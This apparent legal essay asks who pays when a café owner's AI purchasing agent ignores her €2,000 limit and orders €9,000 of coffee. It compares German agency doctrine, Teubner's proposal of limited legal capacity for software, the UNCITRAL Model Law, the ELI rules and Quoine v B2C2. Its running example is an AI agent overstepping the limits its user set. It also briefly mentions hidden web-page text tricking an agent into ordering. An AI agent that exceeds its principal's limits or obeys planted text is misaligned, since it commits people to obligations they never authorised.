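"No more than €2,000 an order" could limit Carlo's authority or merely instruct him on how to use it. German law interprets a declaration as a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand it. If Anna spoke only to Carlo, the interpretation should therefore depend on his position. If she wrote to Bruno that Carlo buys her coffee and mentioned no limit, she conferred authority by a declaration to Bruno, and what she told Carlo privately looks like a mere instruction.

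According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1994/2/23 7Ob621/93* (1994), the Austrian Supreme Court required a genuine restriction of authority to be unmistakable. An unmistakable restriction applies even against outsiders who did not know of it and could not have known. The rule therefore favours Bruno only if Anna's limit was ambiguous. This is hard to justify as protection for trade, because Bruno did not hear what Anna told Carlo, so its clarity gives him no warning.

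Commercial law is more favorable to Bruno. Under section 54 of the German Commercial Code, additional limits on an ordinary commercial authority, which is narrower than Prokura, bind a third party only if he knew or should have known about them. Bruno could then hold Anna to the order if such a purchase is usual for a business like hers, but 375 kg may not be usual for one small café. The 1994 summary cites the corresponding Austrian provision alongside the civil code, so it is unclear how far the court's strict view extends to commercial staff.

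If Carlo is a Prokurist, Anna cannot restrict his authority to €2,000, however clearly she states the limit, and she owes €9,000. Schmidt (2016) reaches the same result in a similar case in *Vertiefung Handels- und Gesellschaftsrecht*, holding the owner to a purchase he refused to pay for. But a very small café might not count as a commercial business under German law, in which case Anna could grant a Prokura only after registering as a merchant.

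Bruno would be in a weaker position if he had known of the limit, or if Carlo's disobedience had been obvious. German lawyers call this *abuse of authority*, and it can defeat a claim even though the representative had the power to make the contract. Lüdde reports a dispute about whether the representative must also know that he is exceeding his instructions. Most scholars think he need not, while the Federal Court of Justice requires such knowledge only for commercial authority. If Anna supervised Carlo carelessly, Bruno would keep part of his claim under the prevailing view.

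French law would probably treat the €2,000 as a limit on Carlo's authority, since article 1155 confines a specific authority to the acts it names. Bruno could then hold Anna to the order only if he legitimately believed that Carlo had authority, which is the French form of apparent authority. Where a representative abuses authority he does have, article 1157 lets the principal annul the contract only if the other party knew of the abuse or could not have been unaware of it. The French code also distinguishes exceeding authority from misusing it, but in both cases it gives more weight to what the supplier knew or believed, which brings it closer to the Roman rule on shop notices.

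## Whether software can be a representative

Carlo could bind Anna because he made a declaration of his own in her name. The AI agent that sent Bruno the order for 375 kg has no legal capacity, and German law does not accept even a six-year-old as a representative. Yet hardly anyone thinks software orders are void. German writers explain these orders in four ways: the order is Anna's own declaration, made with a tool; the agent delivered a message from her; it completed a form she had signed in blank; or the law should treat it as her representative by analogy. The explanations differ on whether Anna can get out of the contract and what doing so would cost her.

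### The user's own declaration

A declaration of will has an outward and an inward side. The outward side is conduct that appears to show an intention to be bound. Müller (2023) explains in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr* that German doctrine divides the inward side into a will to act at all, an awareness of saying something legally significant, and an intention to make this particular transaction. Müller accepts that switching on a purchasing agent satisfies the outward side and shows a will to act. The other two inward elements are harder to establish, because Anna had never heard of Bruno and did not have 375 kg in mind.

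The problem arose before computers existed. Before the German Civil Code came into force in 1900, the jurist Biermann thought that whoever set up a vending machine for chocolate or perfume made a finished offer to the public. Later data-processing systems composed a new declaration for each transaction, so the declarations were no longer prepared in advance. Köhler, whose account Müller takes as the starting point for the modern debate, still attributed them to the operator. He reasoned that the machine only carried out logical operations the operator had fixed beforehand, and that the operator knew which data would produce which declaration and controlled when it went out. Other writers extended this to systems that send declarations without anybody's knowledge, and considered a general intention sufficient.

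The clearest judicial support comes from a 2012 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (X ZR 37/12). In 2009 a man went online and booked return flights from Dresden to Larnaca for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen. He typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") into both name fields for the second passenger, although the form warned that names had to match the passenger's identity document and could not be changed later. The airline's system confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and collected €365.42 for both passengers. When the man phoned with a name, the airline refused to add it. He flew alone and sued for a refund and for the compensation due to passengers denied boarding.

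The court held that the person or firm using a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system. Their meaning depends on how a human recipient may understand them in good faith, not on how the software will probably process them. A human reader would have seen that "not yet known" was not a name and that the customer wanted to choose his companion later. But the customer could not take an automatic confirmation as consent to this, since the form had expressly ruled it out. The parties therefore had no contract for the second seat. The airline had to repay €182.71, and the customer received no compensation for being denied a flight.

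On this approach, Anna herself ordered 375 kg at €24. Bruno had no reason to read the order differently, so she owes €9,000. Her limits do not help her, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The ruling would protect her against a more extreme mistake, such as an order for 37,500 kg, because Bruno could hardly take such an order from a small café at face value, even if his own software accepted it.

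However, the airline's customer had typed every word himself, whereas Anna let software choose the seller, quantity and price. Müller thinks this difference is decisive. The operator Köhler described could predict the declaration from the program and the data, but an AI agent's user sets parameters that make certain behaviour likely and wants the agent to work out the rest. In Müller's view, a general intention at the start cannot replace a decision about a particular contract.

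Müller overstates the problem for purchases like Anna's. In German law, a declaration is not void just because the person who made it did not intend that particular transaction. An order with a typing error is still valid, though the buyer can later avoid it for mistake. Müller concedes that people who run automated trading systems know with certainty that their software will make binding declarations, and the same is true of anyone who tells an agent to buy beans. His doubts are more convincing when the user did not expect any contract. If Anna had only asked the agent to compare coffee prices and it placed an order, it would be much harder to show that she was aware she was making a legal declaration.

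### Negligence and risk

One way to deal with that case is to ask what Anna should have realised. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a declaration by someone who had not known that he was making one. German lawyers now generally accept that such a declaration binds a person who should have known how others would understand his conduct. He can avoid it for mistake on the same terms as he could avoid an order that a messenger had garbled. If Anna did so, she would owe Bruno his wasted freight costs instead of €9,000.

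Müller objects that this rule was made for people who make a declaration by mistake, whereas users deploy agents on purpose. He also fears that users will keep the contracts that turn out well and avoid the others. How serious this risk is depends on what counts as a mistake. Kollmann, who has studied automated securities trading, would let a user avoid a contract if the agent failed to follow the parameters she had set. Anna could then avoid the order from Bruno, but not an order for 100 kg at €20 that she regretted when coffee became cheaper. Müller's stronger objection is that, under section 166, the mistakes that count are those of the person who shaped the declaration, and here that was not Anna.

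Andreas Wiebe's theory does not require a search for a mistake, because it treats intention as only one reason to attribute a declaration to somebody, alongside fault, reliance and control over a risk. The user brings the agent into commerce and can configure and supervise it more easily than anyone who deals with it. On this theory, Anna would owe €9,000 and could not avoid the contract. The argument from control is weaker when the agent is unpredictable, and Wiebe relies on economic reasons for behaviour that nobody could foresee. Those reasons justify making Anna bear the loss rather than Bruno, who could not see her settings, but they do not show that she should ultimately bear it rather than the provider, which built the software that ignored her limits.

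### A message or a signed blank

A messenger theory assumes that the user has already decided everything, so it fits less well the more the agent decides for itself. Müller attributes a version of it to Clemens, who thought that a human being still produced the declaration and the digital system merely transported it. The theory fits a user who reviews a basket in ChatGPT Wallet and approves the payment, but not Anna, because she gave the agent a task and two limits without formulating an order for Bruno. If a messenger garbles an order, section 120 lets the sender avoid it, and a court can compare what the sender said with what arrived. In Anna's case, the court would have no original order to use for that comparison.

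Under the theory of the *blank declaration*, someone signs a form with some or all of its terms left open, and another person fills them in. The completed form counts as the signatory's declaration. Filling it in is a purely factual act that requires no legal capacity, which makes the theory attractive for software. Switching on the agent would correspond to signing the form, and the agent would complete the form when it placed an order.

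German law derives the rules on signed blanks mainly from section 172, which protects people who rely on a written authority that the principal has handed over. A person who voluntarily hands over a signed blank is generally bound by what the holder writes on it, even against instructions, if the person who receives the completed form did not know of the abuse. Anna would therefore have to pay Bruno his €9,000 despite the limits she had set.

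Anna's will extends only to issuing the blank. That is easier to accept when the blank leaves out only a price or a date than when it leaves out the goods, the seller and the number of contracts. Anna's agent has something like a pad of signed forms and can use any number of them. The comparison also works less well if the agent negotiates with Bruno in a chat, because Bruno would watch the agent fill in the terms, whereas the recipient of a completed form usually sees only the signatory's finished declaration.

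### Representation by analogy

Representation avoids these difficulties by treating the decision as the agent's own. Anna then needs only to intend to grant authority. It does not matter that she could not predict the order, since principals often cannot predict what Carlo will do either. But representation requires a declaration by somebody other than Anna. Even section 165, which allows minors to act as representatives, presupposes a representative with some understanding.

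Under the analogy, it would also matter again whether Anna's €2,000 limit was a mere instruction or restricted the agent's authority. If it restricted authority, she could have a defence that is unavailable under the tool theory. Bruno would then bear the loss, since he could not claim against the agent as he could against Carlo.

### Teubner's limited capacity

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner wants to make representation possible by changing the agent's status. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, Teubner (2018) proposes giving software only the capacity its role requires, not full legal personhood. For a purchasing agent, that is the capacity to represent someone.

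Teubner starts from social practice, in which people and firms already treat software agents as participants that act. He sees a company in similar terms, as a chain of communications that cannot be reduced to human beings. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), the legal theorist Marietta Auer objects that communicating does not turn an entity into a legal person. If every system of communication needed legal status, ecosystems and plant communities would have a claim to it as well. She adds that product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, so the law can assign responsibility for a collective activity without creating a new person.

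Teubner's test for which software qualifies is decision under uncertainty. *Digital Personhood*, his English summary, requires the agent to pursue goals and make decisions that nobody can predict, but does not require intelligence, feelings or consciousness. Anna's agent would probably pass, since she could not foresee which sellers and quantities it would choose. Auer answers that unpredictability is merely a technical risk, like those in construction or road traffic. In her view, autonomy in private law means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, and a machine does not gain this ability by becoming more erratic. Her objection is persuasive. A thermostat with a random fault is also unpredictable. Teubner's requirement of goals excludes it, but then unpredictability plays little part in deciding what qualifies.

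Teubner next argues that the law should acknowledge the delegation. He considers it dishonest to pretend that users decided everything themselves when they left real decisions to software. He proposes that the agent should declare its own will in the user's name, and that the analogy with human representatives should make up for its lack of awareness. Auer compares this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. An analogy requires two similar cases, but software cannot make a declaration of its own as a human representative does, and the analogy cannot supply that missing similarity.

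The sociologist Alfons Bora defends Teubner in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), arguing that the law could do without the will and ask instead whom a communication points to as its author. Words such as "I" refer to whoever is speaking, and Bora thinks that software that takes its turn in an exchange can occupy the speaker's position too. In practice, his test may point to the user. When Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Matt Robb's account, the buyer on the doorstep had good reason to think that "I" was Robb. Bora explains how people come to treat something as a speaker, but this doesn't settle whether that speaker should be able to bind someone else.

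Auer also argues that the rules on representation use the threat of personal liability to keep a representative within his authority, and that this threat has no effect on software, even if the law gives it some capital to lose. She thinks it would be more efficient to program the software not to exceed its authority, and expects no difficulty in doing so. The errors of today's shopping agents show that this was too optimistic, but that doesn't make Teubner's proposal workable. An agent that exceeds a €2,000 limit is no more likely to follow a rule about damages. And if its legal capacity covers only representation, it has no assets from which Bruno could recover anything.

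Teubner would also recognise the agent as legally capable for purposes of liability, so that its misconduct counts as a breach for which the firm behind it is liable. He wants to close the gap in liability that arises when the firm can show that it took all proper care. Auer points out that the law leaves many accidental losses with the people who suffer them, and that courts can make a firm's duties of care stricter without treating the software as a helper who has breached them.

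The critics' most practical argument is that contracts made by software can bind its users without giving the software a new status. Thomas Riehm, whom Müller cites, regards the link between will and declaration as already a legal fiction, which the law can adapt to software. The critics are right that Anna and Bruno can have a contract this way, but the results differ because only representation would let Anna argue that the order exceeded the agent's authority. Rejecting Teubner's status therefore tends to favour sellers, which seems justified when they cannot see the limits of that authority and have no agent to sue.

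### The common-law view

Common lawyers have reached a similar position from the definition of agency. Deborah DeMott was the reporter (principal drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. In a May 2026 article, which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, not the legal agent of either.

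She argues that agency is a continuing relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, remains subject to the principal's control and may have to pay for losses, so it needs assets of its own. Software cannot consent, be loyal or pay. DeMott warns against borrowing parts of agency law for anything called an "agent", since words such as "authority" lose their meaning without the rules around them. In Mik's reading, Anna used an instrument and the order is legally hers, however complex or independent the software is, much as under the German tool theory.

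Adrian McCullagh agrees after comparing British, Australian and US law. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he regards "AI agent" as a functional label, not an accurate legal description, because a system without legal personality cannot give assent, take on a fiduciary's duties or act as a trustee.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the opposite approach in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They argued that agency law should apply to software of this kind, so that a user's liability in contract would depend on the authority she had given it. This approach is attractive because courts could distinguish an order within the user's plans from one far outside them, which they cannot do under a pure tool theory. For Anna, the result would again depend on what her limits meant.

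Several recent writers would keep some of agency law without accepting software as a full legal agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds agency law's present tools inadequate for AI agents but would redesign them rather than abandon them. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to identify the problems that such systems create. *The Phantom Agent* describes AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to human principals. It also argues that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind, because courts routinely infer or impute it. This argument weakens the objection that software has no will, but DeMott's point about consent, loyalty and assets would remain even if courts agreed to speak of a machine's intentions.

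### Persons that act through people

Supporters of a new status often point out that companies aren't human either. In a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples are the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the modern company, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) similarly argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* that when a river has legal personhood, the legal person is strictly an organisation connected with a group of people, not the water.

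A company can represent a client, but a director or employee still makes the decision or sets up the system that makes it. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in practice but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for it. The comparison with companies therefore supports Teubner's argument less than it seems to, because the law's willingness to give rights and duties to something that needs people to act for it does not show that something nonhuman can act for people.

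Rajagopalan considers legal personality neither necessary nor sufficient. She distinguishes agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents for which neither can be identified. She applies five doctrines to them: agency, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail in the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. Making such an agent a legal person would give a claimant a defendant to name but no "representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". She would instead require registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and a means of suspending the agent, drawing on the rules for ships, aircraft and vehicles.

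The café case does not belong in that last group, because Bruno knows or can find out that he is dealing with Anna's café. It would come closer if he sold the beans to an agent that gave no user's name and paid from an anonymous wallet. Partial capacity would then do little for him, because a representative with nobody to represent cannot give him a second party to the contract.

### What the agent knew

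Whether software is a representative also affects what Anna is treated as knowing. Suppose her software agent read an online review saying that water had damaged this batch of Bruno's beans, and bought them anyway. Anna never saw the review. If Carlo had read it, his knowledge would count as hers under section 166, and treating the software as a representative would apparently have the same effect. If the software is a tool, a court has to decide whether Anna knew, or should have known, what it had processed.

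Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, separates explicit from implicit machine knowledge and compares them to what people know consciously and unconsciously. A review saved in the agent's log is explicit, since Anna can search for it. Knowledge is implicit if nobody can read it off, such as a pattern linking certain shipments to damage that a neural network may have learned. For implicit knowledge, Hacker contrasts strict attribution with a narrower rule based on how the law treats a person who shuts his eyes to the facts. According to Müller's account of the argument, strict attribution would treat users of AI worse than those who rely on human decisions, because nobody can yet fully interpret what a network contains. The duty to find out should therefore depend on how much effort one can reasonably expect.

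DeMott treats imputed knowledge as an awkward consequence of recognising AI systems as agents. The law would charge users with facts the system knew if those facts were material to its duties. She also sees a benefit, because claimants would not have to prove what happened inside an opaque system. Mik is wary of imputing knowledge this way because the doctrine developed for knowledge in human brains, and what a network stores in its weights (the numerical values it acquires in training) is hard to extract. A user might be deemed to know everything the system had processed or could have inferred. Mik also doubts whether one can properly say that software "knows" anything.

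Her objection is strongest against attributing to a principal whatever a model absorbed in training. It is weaker for the pages and messages that an agent retrieved for a particular purchase, because these are ordinary text. Even so, if an agent reads 500 pages for each order and places three orders a week, Anna would have 1,500 pages a week to check, far more than a café owner can manage. It would be fairer to treat Anna as knowing about a warning that the agent found about the beans it was buying than to treat her as knowing every passing remark in its log.

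The seller's software raises the same issue. The airline in the 2012 case had no program to check names, because one would have cost too much, and no employee seems to have read the booking before the confirmation went out. The court still held that the airline had to understand "not yet known" as a customer's wish to name the passenger later. If Anna's agent had stated her €2,000 limit in the order, and Bruno's system had accepted the order without anyone reading it, Bruno probably could not, under that reasoning, claim that he did not know about the limit.

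## Attribution of automated acts to the user

A legislature can enact a rule of *attribution*, which treats an automated system's act as the act of a particular person. Such a rule can establish who is responsible for an order placed by software without settling whether the software made a declaration, carried a message or filled in a form. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a rule of this kind in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law has legal force only where a state enacts all or part of it.

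### A definition that avoids autonomy

UNCITRAL (2025) defines an *automated system* as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a system can meet the definition even if a person supervises it. If Anna is notified of every order and could cancel it, her agent is still an automated system. A wallet that needs her approval for every purchase probably is not.

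The definition covers both *deterministic* systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and *non-deterministic* ones, whose output is predictable only within a range of probabilities. A program that reorders 10 kg of beans whenever stock runs low therefore falls under the same law as Anna's agent. The guide acknowledges that AI systems differ from older software in pursuing set objectives instead of performing set actions. But it avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that the system has an independent will. The Model Law thus puts the tool theory into statutory form. Teubner thought that unpredictability qualified software for a legal status, but under the Model Law it doesn't affect who answers for the software's acts.

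Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it.

### The person who uses the system

Under article 7, any agreement between the parties on attribution applies first. If Anna and Bruno trade on a platform whose rules specify to whom an order is attributed, those rules apply. Otherwise, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests that a court consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. In the café case, the order is attributed to Anna because she deployed the agent, set its limits and was to receive the coffee.

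UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that a party programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. Anna, however, subscribes to a service that the provider runs and can change without asking her. Article 7 attributes the system's acts according to who uses it, so the provider does not become the buyer of 375 kg of coffee merely because it operates the software. Other law governs any claim Anna has against the provider.

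The Model Law does not displace agency law. If Carlo, Anna's human buyer, runs the software on her behalf, article 7 may attribute the resulting order to him, and the ordinary rules on representation then determine whether it binds her. Attribution removes the need to treat software as a representative, but a firm still needs the law of representation for employees who act for it.

Article 7 also uses "attribution" more narrowly than UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce does. The 1996 law deals with impostors, and can let a recipient rely on a message sent without the purported sender's permission. Article 7 only links the output to a person instead of to the system. If a thief logged into Anna's account and ordered the beans, Article 7 would not settle whether Bruno could hold her to the order.

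A surprising outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. The user need not know what the system is doing at each step, and the court need not examine her state of mind. The difficult case is again the agent that Anna asked only to compare prices. She used the system, but arguably not "for that purpose", since she did not want it to order anything. Bruno would reply that the order was merely unexpected. Because the guide calls for an objective assessment, a court would probably consider what Anna had enabled the agent to do, including whether she had connected it to a payment account.

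### When the other side should have noticed

Attributing the order to Anna does not by itself mean that she owes €9,000, because article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules. One such rule is article 8, which UNCITRAL printed entirely in square brackets to mark it as optional. Article 8 prevents Bruno from relying on the order if Anna could not reasonably have expected it and Bruno knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

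The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces, and presents article 8 as a limited exception. Some participants in the drafting thought a separate rule unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law. Others thought it would help countries whose law had no adequate solution. The compromise left the choice to each state.

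Anna might well satisfy the first condition. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the user, knowing about it, would have refused the resulting contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The order from Bruno fits that description. But the test is what Anna could reasonably have expected, and shopping agents often choose badly, as Visa's trial showed. As such failures become better known, users will find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable. Someone who chooses a notoriously unreliable agent would then get the least protection, which seems fair to the seller.

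Anna fails the second condition in any event, because Bruno did not know of her limits and the price of €24 a kilo gave him no reason to think that something had gone wrong. Her case would be stronger if the agent had stated her limits in its messages, or if it had ordered an absurd quantity such as 37,500 kg. Article 8 also covers errors in programming or transmission and interference by third parties. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into ordering, Bruno could still enforce the order unless he had planted the text himself or had reason to suspect the trick.

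Article 8 restricts only the other party and sets no deadline for objecting. Suppose Bruno did know Anna's limits and the price of coffee then rose to €30. Article 8 would not stop Anna from keeping the cheap beans, although she could have refused them if the price had fallen. A national rule on good faith might prevent her from deciding according to the price, since the article leaves such rules in place.

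### Enactment and the older American statute

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of its texts, issued on 1 September 2026, has columns for model laws up to 2022 but none for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). That doesn't prove that no state has enacted it, but Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, could not yet test the provisions against any national adoption. States may still enact it, since a new Commonwealth model law is meant to make UNCITRAL's recent texts easier to adopt (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). Kern warns that the optional articles could lead to uneven adoption, and suggests that businesses incorporate the Model Law into their contracts by reference in the meantime.

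The United States has had a comparable rule for much longer. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The rest of contract law determines the contract's terms.

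An electronic agent under the Act is a program, not a legal agent. The official comments describe it as a tool whose results are the responsibility of the person who uses it. They also discuss the possibility that programs might learn from experience and modify their own instructions, and leave it to the courts to interpret the definition to account for such programs.

Under section 14, Anna and Bruno can have a contract, but the section has no counterpart to article 8. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. This would help a person who typed 375 instead of 37.5 on Bruno's website, but not Anna, who typed nothing wrong and whose own software caused the problem.

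### Digital assistants for consumers

The Model Law can apply to consumer purchases, but consumer protection law takes precedence. The European Law Institute, a membership organisation that drafts model legislation, has proposed rules for *digital assistants*, AI-driven applications that consumers use in making or performing contracts. Its members adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

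The rules separate the contract under which a provider supplies the assistant from the contract the consumer makes with a business. The consumer, not the assistant, is the party to both. In return, article 6 requires the provider to keep her in control. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the options as a confirmation model, an objection model or a way for the consumer to opt out entirely. Under a confirmation model, the assistant waits for the consumer's approval. An objection model puts more of a burden on the consumer, who has to notice a bad purchase in time to stop it.

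Article 12 addresses conflicts of interest, which could arise if an assistant favoured shops that paid its provider. Article 15 requires a provider to warn its users if it learns of a problematic trader.

Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's acts to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Anna could not rely on it for her café's beans, because she buys them as a business. If instead she asked for 2 kg for her kitchen and the assistant ordered 20 kg, article 8 of the Model Law would require her to show that the seller should have noticed the error. The Institute's summary of article 22 mentions only how far the assistant departed from expectations. If that is the whole test, Anna could escape the contract even if the seller had no way of knowing about the error.

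Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised this concern about fairness to traders at the Institute's webinar. She also doubted whether treating assistants as tools really differs from treating them as agents. Her doubt is well founded because a consumer who is not bound when the assistant acts unexpectedly is in much the same position as a principal whose representative exceeded his authority. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission cautioned that some of the rules might go too far and discourage innovation.

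Article 22 may cost traders less than it first appears. EU law already lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so Anna could often return the extra coffee anyway. Article 22 would matter more where that right does not apply, as with a hotel booking for fixed dates. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* adds that the rules cover the provider's liability to third parties, so a hotel that loses a booking might be able to sue the provider.

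### Three meanings of an unexpected outcome

The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing model terms for automated contracting, which businesses could use without waiting for legislation. The project is scheduled to run until March 2027, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), is a working draft dated 28 May that the Institute has not yet approved. They consider the meaning of an "unexpected outcome" one of the most challenging aspects of the subject, and let the parties choose among three definitions.

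Anna and Bruno had no prior agreement in the original case. To apply the draft, suppose both have joined a wholesale platform that uses the draft's terms and lets members buy coffee through AI agents.

One definition treats an outcome as expected if it falls within the parameters or purposes set in the contract. If the platform's terms allow agents to buy coffee and say nothing about amounts, Anna's order is expected. If the terms cap every order at €2,000, her order is unexpected because it exceeds the cap, and Bruno cannot complain because he accepted the cap when he joined. This definition is easy to apply, but it protects Anna only against risks that the platform addressed in its terms.

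Another definition depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, given the type of system and its purpose under the contract. A court would need evidence about the trade. If cafés on the platform often order several hundred kilos and prices range from €18 to €26, Anna's order is unremarkable. If a small café normally orders 50 kg, she has a good argument. Results would be harder to predict under this definition, but it could cover problems nobody had foreseen.

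The remaining definition treats an outcome as unexpected if it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set "in accordance with this contract". The agent broke both of Anna's limits. If the quoted words mean only that the platform allows members to choose their own limits, the sale does not bind her, and Bruno loses €9,000 in revenue because of settings he could not see. If they mean that a user's settings count only where they reproduce limits in the platform's terms, the definition adds little to the one based on the contract. The draft gives some support to the narrower reading, because another clause requires users to match their settings to any parameters in the contract.

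Even on the wider reading, the definition protects users only from software that departs from its settings. Suppose the agent placed five orders of 100 kg at €20 per kg. Each would comply with both limits, but together they would cost €10,000, twice what the account holds. Anna would have to argue that the agent had missed her broader objective of stocking one café. A definition based on reasonable expectations would suit that case better.

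A separate clause determines what Anna must do about an unexpected outcome. In the simplest version, she is free of the order without doing anything. A weaker version only lets her object promptly and ask Bruno to review the order with her, so he can refuse to release her. The other two versions require her to give prompt notice that she rejects the order. One also lets her accept it but does not specify what happens if she stays silent. The other holds her to the order if she stays silent.

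The choice to accept or reject is valuable when prices move. If coffee rises to €30 a kilo before Anna has to decide, she can accept and save €2,250 over the new price. If it falls to €18, she can reject and avoid overpaying by €2,250. Bruno bears the cost of her choice. Requiring prompt notice reduces that cost, and a fixed deadline of a day would reduce it further. The version that binds a silent user is the best of the four when prices change quickly, because Bruno at least learns soon whether he has a sale.

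### What the programmer knew

If the parties have no such terms, a user may have to rely on the general law of mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied that law to a contract between computers in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Cheong and Zou (2025) recount the facts in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using automated software. In 2017, after Quoine failed to update critical systems, its program could no longer fetch outside market prices. Few orders were left on the exchange, and B2C2's software sold cryptocurrency to two other traders in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

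Quoine argued that the trades never bound the two buyers, because they had believed the prices were close to the market rate. Under the common law of *unilateral mistake*, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it. Under equity, a separate body of judge-made rules, a court can sometimes set a contract aside on less demanding conditions. The majority rejected Quoine's argument under both sets of rules. It held that the buyers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

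The majority also had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no human had made the trades. For a deterministic program, it looked to the programmer's state of mind from when the program was written until the contract was made. A mistake would matter if the programmer had foreseen that somebody might trade under that mistake and had designed the software to exploit it. It would also matter if the programmer or the person running the program learned of the mistake before the trade and let the software continue. The court found no such knowledge on B2C2's side.

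This test makes some sense for a fixed program, because the programmer chose the rule that produced the trade. It works badly for a learning system. Suppose Bruno sells through software that sets its own prices. The software learns from thousands of sales that one brand of shopping agent accepts almost any quote, and it begins charging those agents €60 a kilo instead of €20. Nobody wrote that rule or knew about it. The software would be exploiting the agents' errors, yet an inquiry into the programmer's mind would find nothing wrong. Cheong and Zou also note that when one program writes or modifies another, the relevant instructions may have no human author.

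Even with ordinary shop software, it may be odd to focus on what the programmer knew. A programmer at a software company has never heard of Anna, and Bruno may know far more about what small cafés buy. Harsimar Dhanoa, whom Cheong and Zou cite, likewise thinks the court should have focused on the contracting party, who chose and deployed the program. The part of the test about someone who discovers the mistake and lets the program run could still apply to a learning system, but software can conclude a contract before anyone has had time to check for mistakes.

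In his dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood, given knowledge of the circumstances. He thought such a trader would at once have recognised a fundamental computer failure, as B2C2 did when it learned of the trades. His approach suits learning systems better because it does not depend on how the software works. It resembles article 8 of the Model Law and the German court's approach to the passenger named "not yet known", since all three are based on how a person would have understood the transaction.

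The objection to Mance's test is that it depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought of trades that nobody looked at when they happened. This makes automated contracts less final, especially if the seller has already resold the goods. In *Quoine*, Mance thought that reversing the trades would not harm B2C2 or third parties, but in other cases reversal could cause harm. His test is still preferable if courts confine it to errors as glaring as the one before him. The majority did not rule out a different approach for learning systems, since it limited its own test to deterministic programs and accepted that legislation might become necessary.

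Neither view would help Anna. If the market price is €20 a kilo, a price 250 times higher would be €5,000, while she agreed to €24. An honest seller would see nothing unusual in €24. Her mistake also concerned how her own software would behave, which the majority would probably class as a wrong assumption and not a mistake about a term. Cheong and Zou suggest that the law of unconscionable dealing could fill some of the gaps left by the doctrine of mistake. That might work against a seller whose system exploits defective agents, but Bruno did not exploit anyone.

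### What attribution leaves to other law

The main benefit of attribution is that Bruno knows whom he can hold responsible. He does not have to prove how the agent reached its decision or persuade a court that software can have a will. Anna cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Article 10 of the Model Law extends this beyond contracts by providing that using an automated system does not in itself excuse a breach of the law.

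What she owes is less certain. Suppose Germany and Singapore both enacted article 7 without article 8. The order would be Anna's act in both countries, but a German court might still let her avoid it for mistake and pay only Bruno's wasted costs. In Singapore, the majority's approach in *Quoine* would probably leave her owing €9,000. A shared rule of attribution can therefore lead to very different liabilities, which makes it less useful to businesses that trade across borders.

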